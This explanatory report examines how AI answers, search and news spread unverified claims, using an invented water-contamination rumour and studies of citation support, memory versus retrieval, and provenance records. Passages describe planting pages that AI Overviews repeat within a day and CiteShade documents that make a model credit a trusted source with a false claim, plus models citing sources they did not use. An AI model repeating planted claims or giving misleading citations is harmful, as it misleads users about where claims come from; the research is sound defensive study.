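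### When agreement is strong evidence

Agreement can still be useful evidence. If five people had separately seen test results from the Norbury plant, and their errors were unrelated, the assumptions above would correctly give a 96 per cent chance of contamination. A system that did not combine their reports would leave the resident's estimate at 25 per cent.

Shao and colleagues measured this harm by telling the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were copies, this greatly improved Haiku 5.5's answers. When the three reports from a source had unrelated errors, it made the answers of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol much worse, because the models followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. The added error was about a third as large as the error that even a perfect reasoner makes on these puzzles. The researchers also tried a gentler instruction, telling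 the models that a copy adds nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. This did almost no harm to the answers of any of the four main models.

Rules that require a fixed number of reports both accept false claims and reject true ones. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which half the true claims had a single source and each false claim had ten copies. Accepting any claim after three reports let in every false claim and only a quarter of the true ones. A second rule required two groups of reports that the software had not linked as copies of each other. It still accepted 57 per cent of the false claims, because one missed copy looked like a second source, and it rejected half the true ones.

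Removing the detected copies before a model judged the evidence worked better. Across the four models, it cut the share of copied falsehoods they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths they accepted by at most about 4 points. Even perfect copy detection has limits. Two accounts that privately agree to post the same lie have not copied each other, so a copy detector would miss them. Separate witnesses can also make the same mistake, like the five residents with brown water.

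## Do AI summaries spread unverified claims further than news and search do?

The Norbury resident could have heard the claim about the water without a chatbot. A search engine would have listed the same articles, and national outlet D had the story on its own site. To find out whether AI answers spread unverified claims further, a researcher has to follow the same claim on the same day through an AI answer, search results and the news.

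### What "further" means

A system that repeats every rumour with a clear note that nobody has confirmed it launders nothing. The comparison therefore needs both how often a route carries the claim and how often it drops the claim's verification status along the way. Multiplying the two gives the share of answers or pages that launder the claim, and dividing the AI figure by the search figure gives a ratio:

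*R* = (share of AI answers that carry the claim × share of those that drop its status) ÷ (share of results pages that carry the claim × share of those that drop its status)

If *R* is above 1, AI answers launder more than search does. Replacing the results pages with a sample of news stories on the same subject gives the ratio for news. The figures in this table are invented.

| Route | Carries the claim | Drops its status when it carries the claim | Launders the claim |
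|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Results pages | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |

Here *R* is 2.4 divided by 1.6, or 1.5. The AI system repeats half as many rumours as search but launders more of them, because it drops their unverified status three times as often. An auditor who counted only repeated rumours would have rated the AI system twice as safe as search. To do better than search, it would have to drop the status of fewer than 40 per cent of the rumours it repeats.

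Dropping the status is easy to define for a short answer but harder for a results page. Site A's entry might include the words "according to a post" while D's headline, higher up, states without a hedge that the water is contaminated. If one visible hedge anywhere on the page counts as keeping the status, search will appear to drop it rarely and *R* will be high. If the hedge has to be in the top result, search will appear to drop the status much more often.

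The ratio is also unreliable in small samples because laundering is rare. With 500 questions for each route, the invented shares give 12 laundered answers and 8 laundered results pages, which is compatible with a true ratio from about 0.6 to 3.6. With 5,000 questions each, the range narrows to about 1.1 to 2.0.

### How often AI answers carry a rumour

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of an annual survey by a journalism research centre in Oxford, says that Google withholds Overviews for some news queries, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a row of original reporting instead. In its British examples, a search for the latest news about the Iran war produced no Overview, but a search for background to the war did. If Google treated the Norbury rumour as breaking news, its Overviews would launder nothing on the first day and *R* would be zero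 for that product.

Google may not recognize a small town's rumour as breaking news, though, and a question about drinking water also resembles a health question. The share of searches that produce an Overview varies with the sample and the wording. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the searches of ordinary American users early that year and found Overviews on about 42 per cent. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used 3,611 benchmark health questions, the figure was 96.4 per cent. Among the trending queries that Xu and colleagues collected, 55.5 per cent of those beginning with "is" produced an Overview, compared with 84.3 per cent of those beginning with "how".

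Chatbots do well on fresh news when the question is sound. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports over 14 days in February 2026. Four of the six answered more than 90 per cent correctly. Scores were 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. More than 70 per cent of the errors came from retrieval, and a model that found the right article usually gave the right answer.

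When the researchers slipped a false detail into the question, systems that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on sound questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64 per cent of the time. Someone who asks when the Norbury water will be safe again is asking this kind of question. The test probably overstates how well chatbots handle rumours, because the BBC is easy to find online and had already published the correct facts, whereas a new rumour often falls into a data void. Suzgun and colleagues didn't put the same questions to an ordinary search engine, and a false premise can skew search results too.

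The evidence on source selection is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' data, Google's Overviews cited more credible websites than the full first page of search results, which should lower the number of rumours they carry. On health questions, however, *Does the Citation Matter?* found that the cited pages scored below the top five search results on four of six credibility criteria. AI systems may also miss some careful reporting. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that websites that block Google's AI crawler are significantly less likely to appear in AI answers than in ordinary results, and Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block such crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. If the one newspaper that phoned the water company had blocked the crawler, its report might appear in the search results but not in the Overview.

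Claims can also linger after someone exposes them. In March 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, revealed that chatbots were recommending a nonexistent wristband called "Apollo 9". According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), some users were still getting the recommendation a day later, although most chatbots had corrected their answers. By then, an ordinary search results page might have put the exposé at the top, but it might also have kept listing the planted pages below it.

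### How often each route drops the status

Models often drop hedges and attributions when they summarize. In one test, assistants added a caveat to only about a quarter of the unreliable planted content they used. No equivalent count exists for search results pages. A search engine mostly copies a page's wording, so it adds few distortions of its own, but it also copies headlines, which often sound firmer than the stories below them. The 20 per cent in the invented example could therefore be much too low for search.

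AI chatbots can repeat a claim without the source's warning that it is false. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024 about "bixonimania", an invented eye condition supposedly caused by screens. At least one of the preprints stated that the entire paper was made up, and the texts thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini and ChatGPT also treated it as real.

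The chatbots were 2024 versions, and it is unclear whether a search engine would have done better, since its users would have seen a preprint's title and perhaps a line or two of text. Some scientists also failed to pass on the warning when they cited the preprints in their own papers, presumably without reading them.

Nobody seems to have measured all four shares in the ratio for the same set of claims. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* comes close by comparing the sources that Google Search, Gemini and AI Overviews use for the same queries, but it leaves the spread of misinformation to future research. Xu and colleagues also covered both routes, but they rated websites rather than the rumours on them. Vykopal and colleagues counted cited disinformation sources rather than repeated claims. Whether *R* is above or below 1 is therefore unknown, and it may well differ between a contamination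 scare on its first day and an old falsehood that fact-checkers have already addressed.

### What readers do with the answer

The ratio counts answers and pages, but its effect on people depends on how many of them open a source, where they might find the words that the summary left out. Agarwal and Sen measured this in a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 American desktop users in January 2026, had them install a Chrome extension, and recorded their searches for up to two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people and removed the Overviews for 374, closing the gap so that the page looked normal. Over 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many dropped out or found ways round it that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory.

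On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38 per cent fewer than the 0.61 made by those whose Overview the extension had removed. The share of searches without any such click was 72 per cent with the Overview and 54 per cent without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no Overview, which served as a check. PPC Land reports that a June 2026 revision of the paper put the fall in clicks at 39.8 per cent and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5 per cent.

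The whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80 per cent of them appear. Agarwal and Sen didn't randomise the position, so the kind of question may explain part of this pattern. In a later article, they report that links inside the Overviews accounted for only about 8 per cent of all clicks, and that users who lost their Overviews were as satisfied with their searches as those who kept them.

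*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an earlier observational study, also found fewer clicks when an Overview appeared. Users clicked a search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The experiment is better evidence because people may click less anyway on the kinds of question that trigger Overviews.

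To apply these figures to the invented example, suppose that everyone who clicks learns that the claim is unconfirmed, and everyone else knows only what the page showed. AI answers would then leave twice as many people with a laundered claim as search would (1.5 × 72/54 = 2.0). This assumption overstates the benefit of clicking, since a resident who opened D's article would find no warning there either. The experiment also covered all kinds of searches, from shopping to sport, and its users may behave differently when they are worried about their water.

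Ordinary search often doesn't send people to the sources either. In the same data, more than half of these searches still ended without a visit to any website when the Overviews were removed. Most of those users would have seen only headlines and snippets, so a results page that omits that a rumour is unverified misleads them in much the same way as an AI summary.

The best evidence on how many people use standalone chatbots for news is self-reported. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10 per cent of people said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, but only 1 per cent called it their main source. Chatbots therefore reach a much smaller news audience than the Overviews, which Google says more than two billion people see.

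Across the 27 markets where the survey asked, 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often click through from AI answers to the original news source, against 19 per cent for search and 17 per cent for social media. Only 9 per cent of respondents in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4 per cent represents a little under half of the users. *‘Unsettled Time’*, an article by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, gives the figure for users as 42 per cent. The survey therefore doesn't show that chatbot users click through less than search users. Comparing the two groups would require the same calculation for search, which has far more users.

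Some coverage of the survey lost this distinction. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44 per cent of active users trust AI news and "only 4 percent" regularly click through, and a reader would naturally take both as shares of the same group. The 4 percent figure is accurate and its source is named, but without its denominator it makes chatbot users seem about ten times less likely to click through regularly than they reported.

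People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, so 42 per cent may be too high. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of chatbot users in Germany only sometimes click on the sources, which was the most common answer. Those who click are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them to assess how reliable a source is. That could help the Norbury resident if the chatbot looks for the origin of the claim instead of just counting outlets.

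Readers' distrust of chatbots could offset some of the laundering. Only 20 per cent of all respondents trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 32 per cent for search engines. But 44 per cent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, and they are the people who would read the answer about Norbury.

### When AI text returns as a source

A claim can also travel from an AI answer back to the web and into later answers. Someone publishes text that a model wrote, a search engine indexes the page, and an answer engine retrieves it as evidence. If a local blog posted the chatbot's answer about Norbury, the next resident to ask could get five outlets instead of four.

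The best-known example concerns a Google update that never happened. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for news about search engine optimization, her field. Its answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". She knew that Google had stopped naming such updates years before. She checked the two cited articles, both on marketing agencies' blogs, and judged them to be AI-generated. Other sites repeated the story. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were still describing how the update had changed search rankings.

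Ray's working theory is that one AI-written article invents a detail, other automated sites copy it, and the copies then serve as citations. Nobody has identified the first article, and a person could have made the mistake that the software spread.

She then tested part of the mechanism. In January 2026 she published an AI-generated article about another invented update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews were presenting the update as real, although her blog was the only source. ChatGPT repeated it too, but with a note that it didn't match Google's official announcements. A BBC journalist got similar results, though not from Anthropic's Claude, by declaring on his little-read personal site that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Google replied that such questions fall into data voids and that it was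 working to stop Overviews from appearing for them.

A data void explains these results without any loop. The loop appeared when other websites and news feeds automatically picked up Ray's article. She deleted it after people told her they had seen the fake news elsewhere. Deleting the original leaves the copies in place but removes the page that would have shown where they came from.

In a second case, from July 2025, Chinese media reported that the AI company DeepSeek had apologized to the actor Wang Yibo because its chatbot had linked him to a criminal case. The company had not apologized. The chatbot had generated the apology, along with a court judgment that doesn't exist. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025) collects dozens of articles about the episode, one of which describes a cycle in which AI generates false news,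 the media spread it, and AI systems learn and repeat it.

The OECD page is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because software wrote its summaries of the articles. The summaries also disagree about the cause, with some blaming the model alone and others saying that the actor's fans had fed it false material. The headlines are good evidence of the media's mistake, but there is much less evidence for the last step, in which chatbots picked up the false reports again.

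A related problem affected Chinese stock markets earlier that year, when false reports that companies were working with DeepSeek appeared online and DeepSeek's chatbot picked them up and repeated them. Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* (2025) reports that twelve listed companies issued denials within about a week.

AI answers now sometimes cite AI-generated text directly. Grokipedia, the AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, went online in October 2025. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that The Guardian found Grokipedia content in ChatGPT's answers. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes The Verge's finding that Google's AI tools, Perplexity and Microsoft had also begun citing it, though it remained a minor source overall. More broadly, about 16 per cent of the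 pages cited by four answer engines appeared to be AI-generated.

This return path can fail to show up in the ratio *R* at all. Search engines list the same recycled pages that answer engines use, so the loop can raise both the numerator and the denominator. If the share of laundered AI answers doubled from 2.4 to 4.8 per cent and the share of laundered results pages doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent, *R* would still be 1.5, although twice as many people would have seen the rumour in its laundered form. To detect the loop, a researcher would have to repeat the measurement over days or weeks and trace which new pages came from AI answers.

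### AI summaries in the newsroom

A loop that runs through newspapers would do the most harm, because answer engines and readers both give newspapers more weight than blogs. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of 1,500 American newspapers, which estimated that about 9 per cent of new articles were partly or fully AI-generated. Newspapers rarely disclosed this, and AI use was most common at smaller, local titles, the kind that would cover Norbury first.

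That figure counts text that AI wrote, so it includes articles that software wrote from a reporter's own notes and misses claims that a reporter copied from an AI Overview and wrote up herself. There seems to be no published measurement of how often journalists copy claims this way. In *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, the media consultant Katya Gorchinskaya recalls an informal poll of media representatives and diplomats in Warsaw. She asked who had looked up a fact with generative AI and acted on it without going to the primary source, and most of them raised their hands. The poll doesn't show how many of those were journalists or whether they published the facts they looked up.

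Gorchinskaya mainly worries that if readers stop visiting the outlets that check facts, those outlets will lose income and some will close, leaving more of the supply of information to people with something to sell or a lie to spread. Xu and colleagues provide some support for this. They report that at least half of the pages that Google's Overviews cite carry display advertising, so each lost visit tends to cost the publisher money. Gorchinskaya gives no figures on whether these losses have already reduced the amount of checking. If they did, users of ordinary search would suffer as well, because no outlet would have made the call to the Norbury water company.

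## Does a citation show where a claim came from?

A citation can be faithful, meaning that the cited page supports the claim and influenced the answer, even if the claim originated elsewhere. A resident who sees a link to national outlet D beside the chatbot's sentence about Norbury will probably conclude that the claim came from D, but it originated there only if D's reporters learned of the contamination themselves. Researchers have workable methods for measuring support and rough ones for measuring influence, but they seldom test for origin.

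Support, influence and origin occur in many combinations. The table lists pages the chatbot might cite for the sentence "The Norbury water plant is contaminated".

| Cited page | Support | Influence | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's article, which the model drew on | Yes | Yes | No |
| D's article, which software attached after the model had drawn on C's | Yes | No | No |
| A water company notice about an investigation, which the model misread as confirmation | No | Yes | No |
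| The anonymous post, which the model drew on | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The "according to" test

Most research on citations concerns whether the cited source supports the claim. The usual standard, "attributable to identified sources", comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), a Google paper by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues. A system meets this standard if it supplies a passage with its statement and an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, with the sentence "According to this passage, [statement]."

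The evaluator first has to complete the statement, because sentences in a conversation often depend on earlier ones. In the paper's example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The evaluator expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The passage never states his age, but it says he was born in February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968. A reader can work out his age from these dates, so the statement counts as attributable. The evaluator also interprets the statement as of a specific time, since a sentence like "he died over 15 years ago" is true in some years and false in others.

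In Norbury, the result depends on how strictly the evaluator reads. D's article attributes the contamination claim to "local media". A strict evaluator would accept "According to D, local media report contamination" but might reject "According to D, the plant is contaminated", because D's reporter never asserted that directly. A lenient evaluator would accept both. Even a strict evaluator would accept the chatbot's answer that several outlets report contamination, because D's article refers to the media in the plural.

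The evaluator also judges a different sentence from the one the resident reads. "According to D, the plant is contaminated" is about D's article, but the resident sees only "the plant is contaminated", which is about the water. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is true. They leave source quality to other measures and assume that a system may choose its sources for their trustworthiness.

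Human evaluators are slow, so developers often automate the test with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The software pairs each atomic claim in an answer with the page cited for it, and counts the claim as supported if the entailment score is high enough. Some auditors use a general language model instead.

### How often cited pages support the answer

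In late May and early June 2025, broadcasters in a study the EBU ran with the BBC put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, with significant problems in 31 per cent of the answers.

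Gemini accounted for more than half of the sourcing problems. Its rate was 72 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18 per cent.

These figures count whole answers, which can contain many claims, and include answers with no sources to check, so they don't measure the share of unsupported claims. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42 per cent of its answers. In 54 per cent, the evaluators noted phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with a link to another outlet or no link. The EBU suggests that the questions may have encouraged this, because each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

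The evaluators also had an interest in the result, because they worked for the broadcasters whose content the assistants were using, and those broadcasters want more control over that use. Still, anyone could check many of the examples. For example, Perplexity listed 19 web addresses under an answer about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar but referred to only three of them in the text. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look like research but don't support the claims.

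The products have changed since then. The study found that, in the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in the first round to 37 per cent about six months later.

Google's AI Overviews on health questions still had many unsupported statements in September 2026. *Does the Citation Matter?* split 3,474 of these Overviews into 24,060 statements and used HallOumi, an openly available classifier, to compare each statement with its cited pages. HallOumi could check 12,175 statements and judged 47.1 per cent of those supported. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

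The researchers checked 100 statements by hand and disagreed with HallOumi on 19. In 16 of those, they found support for a statement that HallOumi had marked as unsupported. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7 per cent, with a plausible range of 45.3 to 68.6 per cent. Another 4,996 statements were factual claims without any citation. When these are included, only about 40 per cent of the factual statements the researchers could assess had a citation that supported them.

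By the corrected estimate, about 43 per cent of the cited statements were unsupported, compared with the 11.0 per cent that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches. The questions probably explain part of the gap. The health questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation, and support was lower for the more complex ones. The studies also used different checkers, and Xu and colleagues' was a general language model. Nobody has run both checkers on the same Overviews, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from Google's answers and how much from the measurement.

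The share of supported statements also had almost no correlation (0.01) with medical quality, which the researchers graded against criteria written by physicians. Overviews that cited nothing earned 40.4 per cent of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2 per cent. One possible explanation is that the model writes largely from what it learned in training and Google's system then finds pages that seem to fit. The researchers couldn't test this because it would require comparing the answers with ones the model wrote without retrieved pages.

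### Changing a fact to see what the model repeats

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the same suspicion on models they could run themselves. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, works as follows:

1. A model answers a question from a set of retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Software finds a value, usually a year or another number, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
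3. It replaces that value throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
4. The model answers the same question again from the altered passages.
5. If the new answer contains the false value, the model took it from the passages. If the answer still contains the original value, the model took it from memory, meaning from what it had learned in training. The researchers discard answers that contain neither value.

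They also excluded questions that mentioned the value, since a model could then have copied it from the question.

The researchers changed the relevant year to 1952 in passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, but one model still dated the film to 1977 from memory and cited three of the altered passages. The same model wrote that the first iPhone appeared in 1967, as the altered passages stated. By this definition, the iPhone answer is false but faithful to its source.

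The researchers ran the test on small models that anyone can download, five versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model answered 800 factual questions. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Claims from memory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
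| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, presumably because they store more information. Llama relied on it more often than even the Qwen model nearly twice its size, so size isn't the only influence. The four largest models attached citations to between 89 and 100 per cent of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Readers therefore can't tell the two apart by whether a claim has a citation.

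The rates depend on how implausible the false value is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory in 4.6 per cent of cases when the researchers moved a date by two to five years, and in 16.3 per cent when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Ignoring an absurd date is reasonable, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how often the model ignores its sources in ordinary use.

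About a quarter of the largest Qwen model's answers were more useful because they gave the planted value and then flagged it as doubtful. For example, the model wrote that the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029 and added that the dates seemed "unusually high".

Small details of the method also affect the measured rates. An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title. This roughly doubled the rates.

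The researchers then tested whether entailment models could pick out the claims that came from memory, scoring each model on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four entailment models, each tried on the answers of all six language models, averaged 0.53. The best score, 0.65, was based on only six claims from memory.

Abbas and colleagues explain this by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it has written. The explanation makes sense for ordinary answers, but it doesn't fit this experiment well. The researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so none of the cited passages they examined contained the year or number in a claim from memory. A program that searched the cited passage for that year would have caught almost all of these claims, yet the entailment models gave them slightly higher support scores on average. The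 experiment therefore shows mainly that these entailment models overlook a wrong year, which is worrying because support checks depend on them.

A better detector compared the probability the model assigned to the disputed value with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79 on the same scale, but even at its best, fewer than half of the claims it flagged came from memory. This is largely because a model can take a fact from the passages even when it could produce it from memory. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

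The detector needs the model's word probabilities, which companies don't reveal for their leading models. The substitution test needs only control over the passages, so the makers of answer engines could run it on their own products, but it works only on claims that contain a number. Nobody has shown whether the rise with model size continues beyond 14 billion parameters.

In Norbury, the chatbot couldn't have learned about the rumour in training on the day it appeared, so its claim must have come from the retrieved pages. If all four articles said that a filter failed on 3 May, an auditor could change the date to 9 May in each one, and the chatbot would presumably answer "9 May". But a year later, a model trained on the four articles could repeat the contamination claim from memory and cite the town council's page about the plant, where the resident would find no trace of how the rumour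 spread.

### Removing sources one at a time

Changing a value in every passage at once can show that the model used the passages but not which one it used. For that, researchers usually remove one source at a time, a method called leave-one-out deletion:

1. The model answers with all the sources in its input, and software records how probable each possible next word was at every point in the answer.
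2. The software removes one source and records the probabilities for the same answer again.
3. It calculates how much the probabilities changed. That change is the influence of the missing source.
4. It restores the source and repeats the process with the next one.

*CiteShade* measures the influence of source *i* as Δ*ᵢ* = KL(*p*(answer | question, all sources) ‖ *p*(answer | question, all sources except *i*)). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The calculation leaves out the citation markers so that it measures influence on the answer's content.

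Copies can defeat this method. In this invented example, the chatbot has retrieved the articles from A, B, C and D.

| Articles in the model's input | Probability that the model reports contamination |
|---|---|
| All four | 96% |
| All except D's | 95% |
| All except C's | 95% |
| None | 3% |

Removing any single article changes almost nothing because the other three contain the same claim, so each seems to have had hardly any influence, although together they determined the answer. Removing all four at once would reveal their combined influence, but the auditor would first have to recognize that they are copies. Abbas and colleagues found that leave-one-out deletion was a weak way of identifying claims that came from memory, with scores from 0.54 to 0.67, and they also attribute this weakness to overlapping evidence.

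Deletion is more promising against the planted documents in *CiteShade*, which can make a model credit a trusted source with a false claim. The paper found support checks insufficient to catch this, even though the trusted source doesn't contain the claim. It proposes subtracting the cited source's influence from that of the most influential source. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the software flags the answer and the model answers again.

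On one small open model, this caught about ten of 13 manipulated citations (77 per cent) in an easier version of the attack and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of honest answers. In a harder version, it caught about six of 13 (46 per cent) and wrongly flagged 15 per cent. Each test used 100 questions, 13 of which produced a manipulated citation.

Manipulation would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use, so false alarms would matter more. If one answer in 100 were manipulated, only about 11 per cent of the flags would be correct in the easier case and 3 per cent in the harder one. A wrong flag does little harm if the model just answers again, since the defence didn't reduce the quality of honest answers in the tests. Wrong flags would be a serious problem if the system showed each flag to users as a warning.

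The defence also works poorly on models that cite heavily. Their unmanipulated citations often point to a source that wasn't the most influential, so the software can't distinguish them from manipulated ones. With the threshold at zero, it wrongly flagged 28 to 45 per cent of these models' unmanipulated answers. An attacker who knew about the defence got 21 manipulated citations in 100 questions instead of 13.

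The harder version also shows why testing a source's influence can't replace checking whether it supports the claim. The planted document was the most influential source in only five of the 13 manipulated answers. In most of the others, the most influential source was the trusted one, which didn't contain the false claim, so a test of influence alone would accept those citations.

### When the cited page is a copy

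In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. They took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers, choosing ones for which an ordinary Google search returned the original within the first three results, and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3.

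The result is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers asked each question only once, the tools have changed since, and few people paste in a paragraph to find its publisher. But some of the mistakes were citations to copies of the right article. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of Texas Tribune articles in three of ten cases. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler. A copy contains the excerpt word for word, so it would pass any support check. If the tool had retrieved only the copy, the citation would be faithful too.

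The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which accompanied the broadcasters' study, lists 14 kinds of sourcing failure. The one closest to source laundering is the failure to credit the news agency behind a republished story. For example, Perplexity attributed information about the Myanmar earthquake to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, though the cited articles consisted almost entirely of agency material and carried a joint byline. Omitting the credit does little harm when the origin is a professional agency, and a reader who opened the article would see the agency's name, but D's readers have no such byline.

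The EBU toolkit also describes an answer in which Gemini cited a shared Gemini conversation for a statement about Denmark and Greenland. If that conversation contained the statement, the citation would pass a support check, but the reader would still have no evidence beyond a chatbot's answer.

Radio France found a longer chain of sources when it asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini's answer included the claim that the gesture was one of Musk's appeals to white supremacists and conspiracy theorists. It attributed this to a Wikipedia page but gave no link. The evaluators found that the page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article. The EBU calls this a dead end, though a subscriber could have read the article.

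"Some media outlets" is as vague as D's "local media", but the Wikipedia editors had added a reference. D's article has none, so the Norbury resident can click the chatbot's citation and confirm that the claim is there, but the article won't help them trace it to the anonymous post.

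## How can the origin of a claim be recorded or reconstructed?

The Norbury resident's search ends at national outlet D because no outlet recorded where the claim had appeared before. Publishers and software could record each step as a claim spreads. Otherwise, someone can reconstruct the steps later from pages that are still online. A record made at the time is more reliable, but every outlet that handles the claim has to contribute to it. Reconstruction doesn't require anyone's cooperation, though deleted pages and missing links can leave gaps that can only be filled by guessing.

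### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model for provenance records. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability.

An entity is a thing, such as the anonymous post or an article. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, as a rewrite does. An agent is a person, organization or program that bears responsibility. Recording site B's part in the Norbury story takes four statements:

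- An editor at site B carried out a rewrite.
- The rewrite used site A's article.
- The rewrite produced site B's article.
- Site B's article derives from site A's article.

If each outlet had a derivation statement, software could follow the claim from D back to the post. The W3C data model also includes "bundles", which let people record the provenance of a provenance record. That would help if someone forged the record.

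PROV has a relation for primary sources, meaning material from someone with direct knowledge of the subject. Nobody could honestly apply it to the Norbury post without knowing who wrote it. PROV is otherwise neutral about how far to believe an entity. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) criticizes this neutrality, citing Wikidata, the public database that serves Wikipedia, as an example. Wikidata stores statements with their sources and a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated, and software that reads them has to make any finer distinctions between fact and doubt. A contamination claim from a laboratory report and one from an anonymous post could have the same form and rank.

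### A record for the Norbury claim

The following record adds what PROV leaves out. The times are as invented as the town.

| Field | Entry | Evidence for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The Norbury water plant is contaminated | Text of the post |
| First appearance found | Anonymous account on a social network, Monday 08:10 | Saved copy of the post |
| Hop 1 | Site A, Monday 11:30, "according to a post" | Link to the post |
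| Hop 2 | Site B, Monday 14:00, "reports say" | Several phrases in common with A's earlier story |
| Hop 3 | Regional paper C, Monday 19:00, cites site B | B's name in the article |
| Hop 4 | National outlet D, Tuesday 07:00, cites "local media" | The same misspelling of the plant manager's name as in C |
| Independent origins found | 1 | All four hops lead back to the post |
| Checked by | Nobody found | No article mentions a call to the water company |
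| Verification status | Unverified, as of Tuesday 12:00 | The two rows above |

The third column separates what the record-keeper saw from what she inferred. Hops 1 and 3 are based on a link and a name, while hops 2 and 4 are inferences that an editor at B or D could correct. The status includes a time because the water company might publish test results that afternoon.

The number of origins and the status are separate fields because a single origin can be reliable. If the company's laboratory had announced the contamination and ten newspapers had repeated it, the record would show one origin and a confirmed claim. Jiao and colleagues added the number of independent sources to their record after finding that its labels didn't cover cases where other pages repeat a single reliable source.

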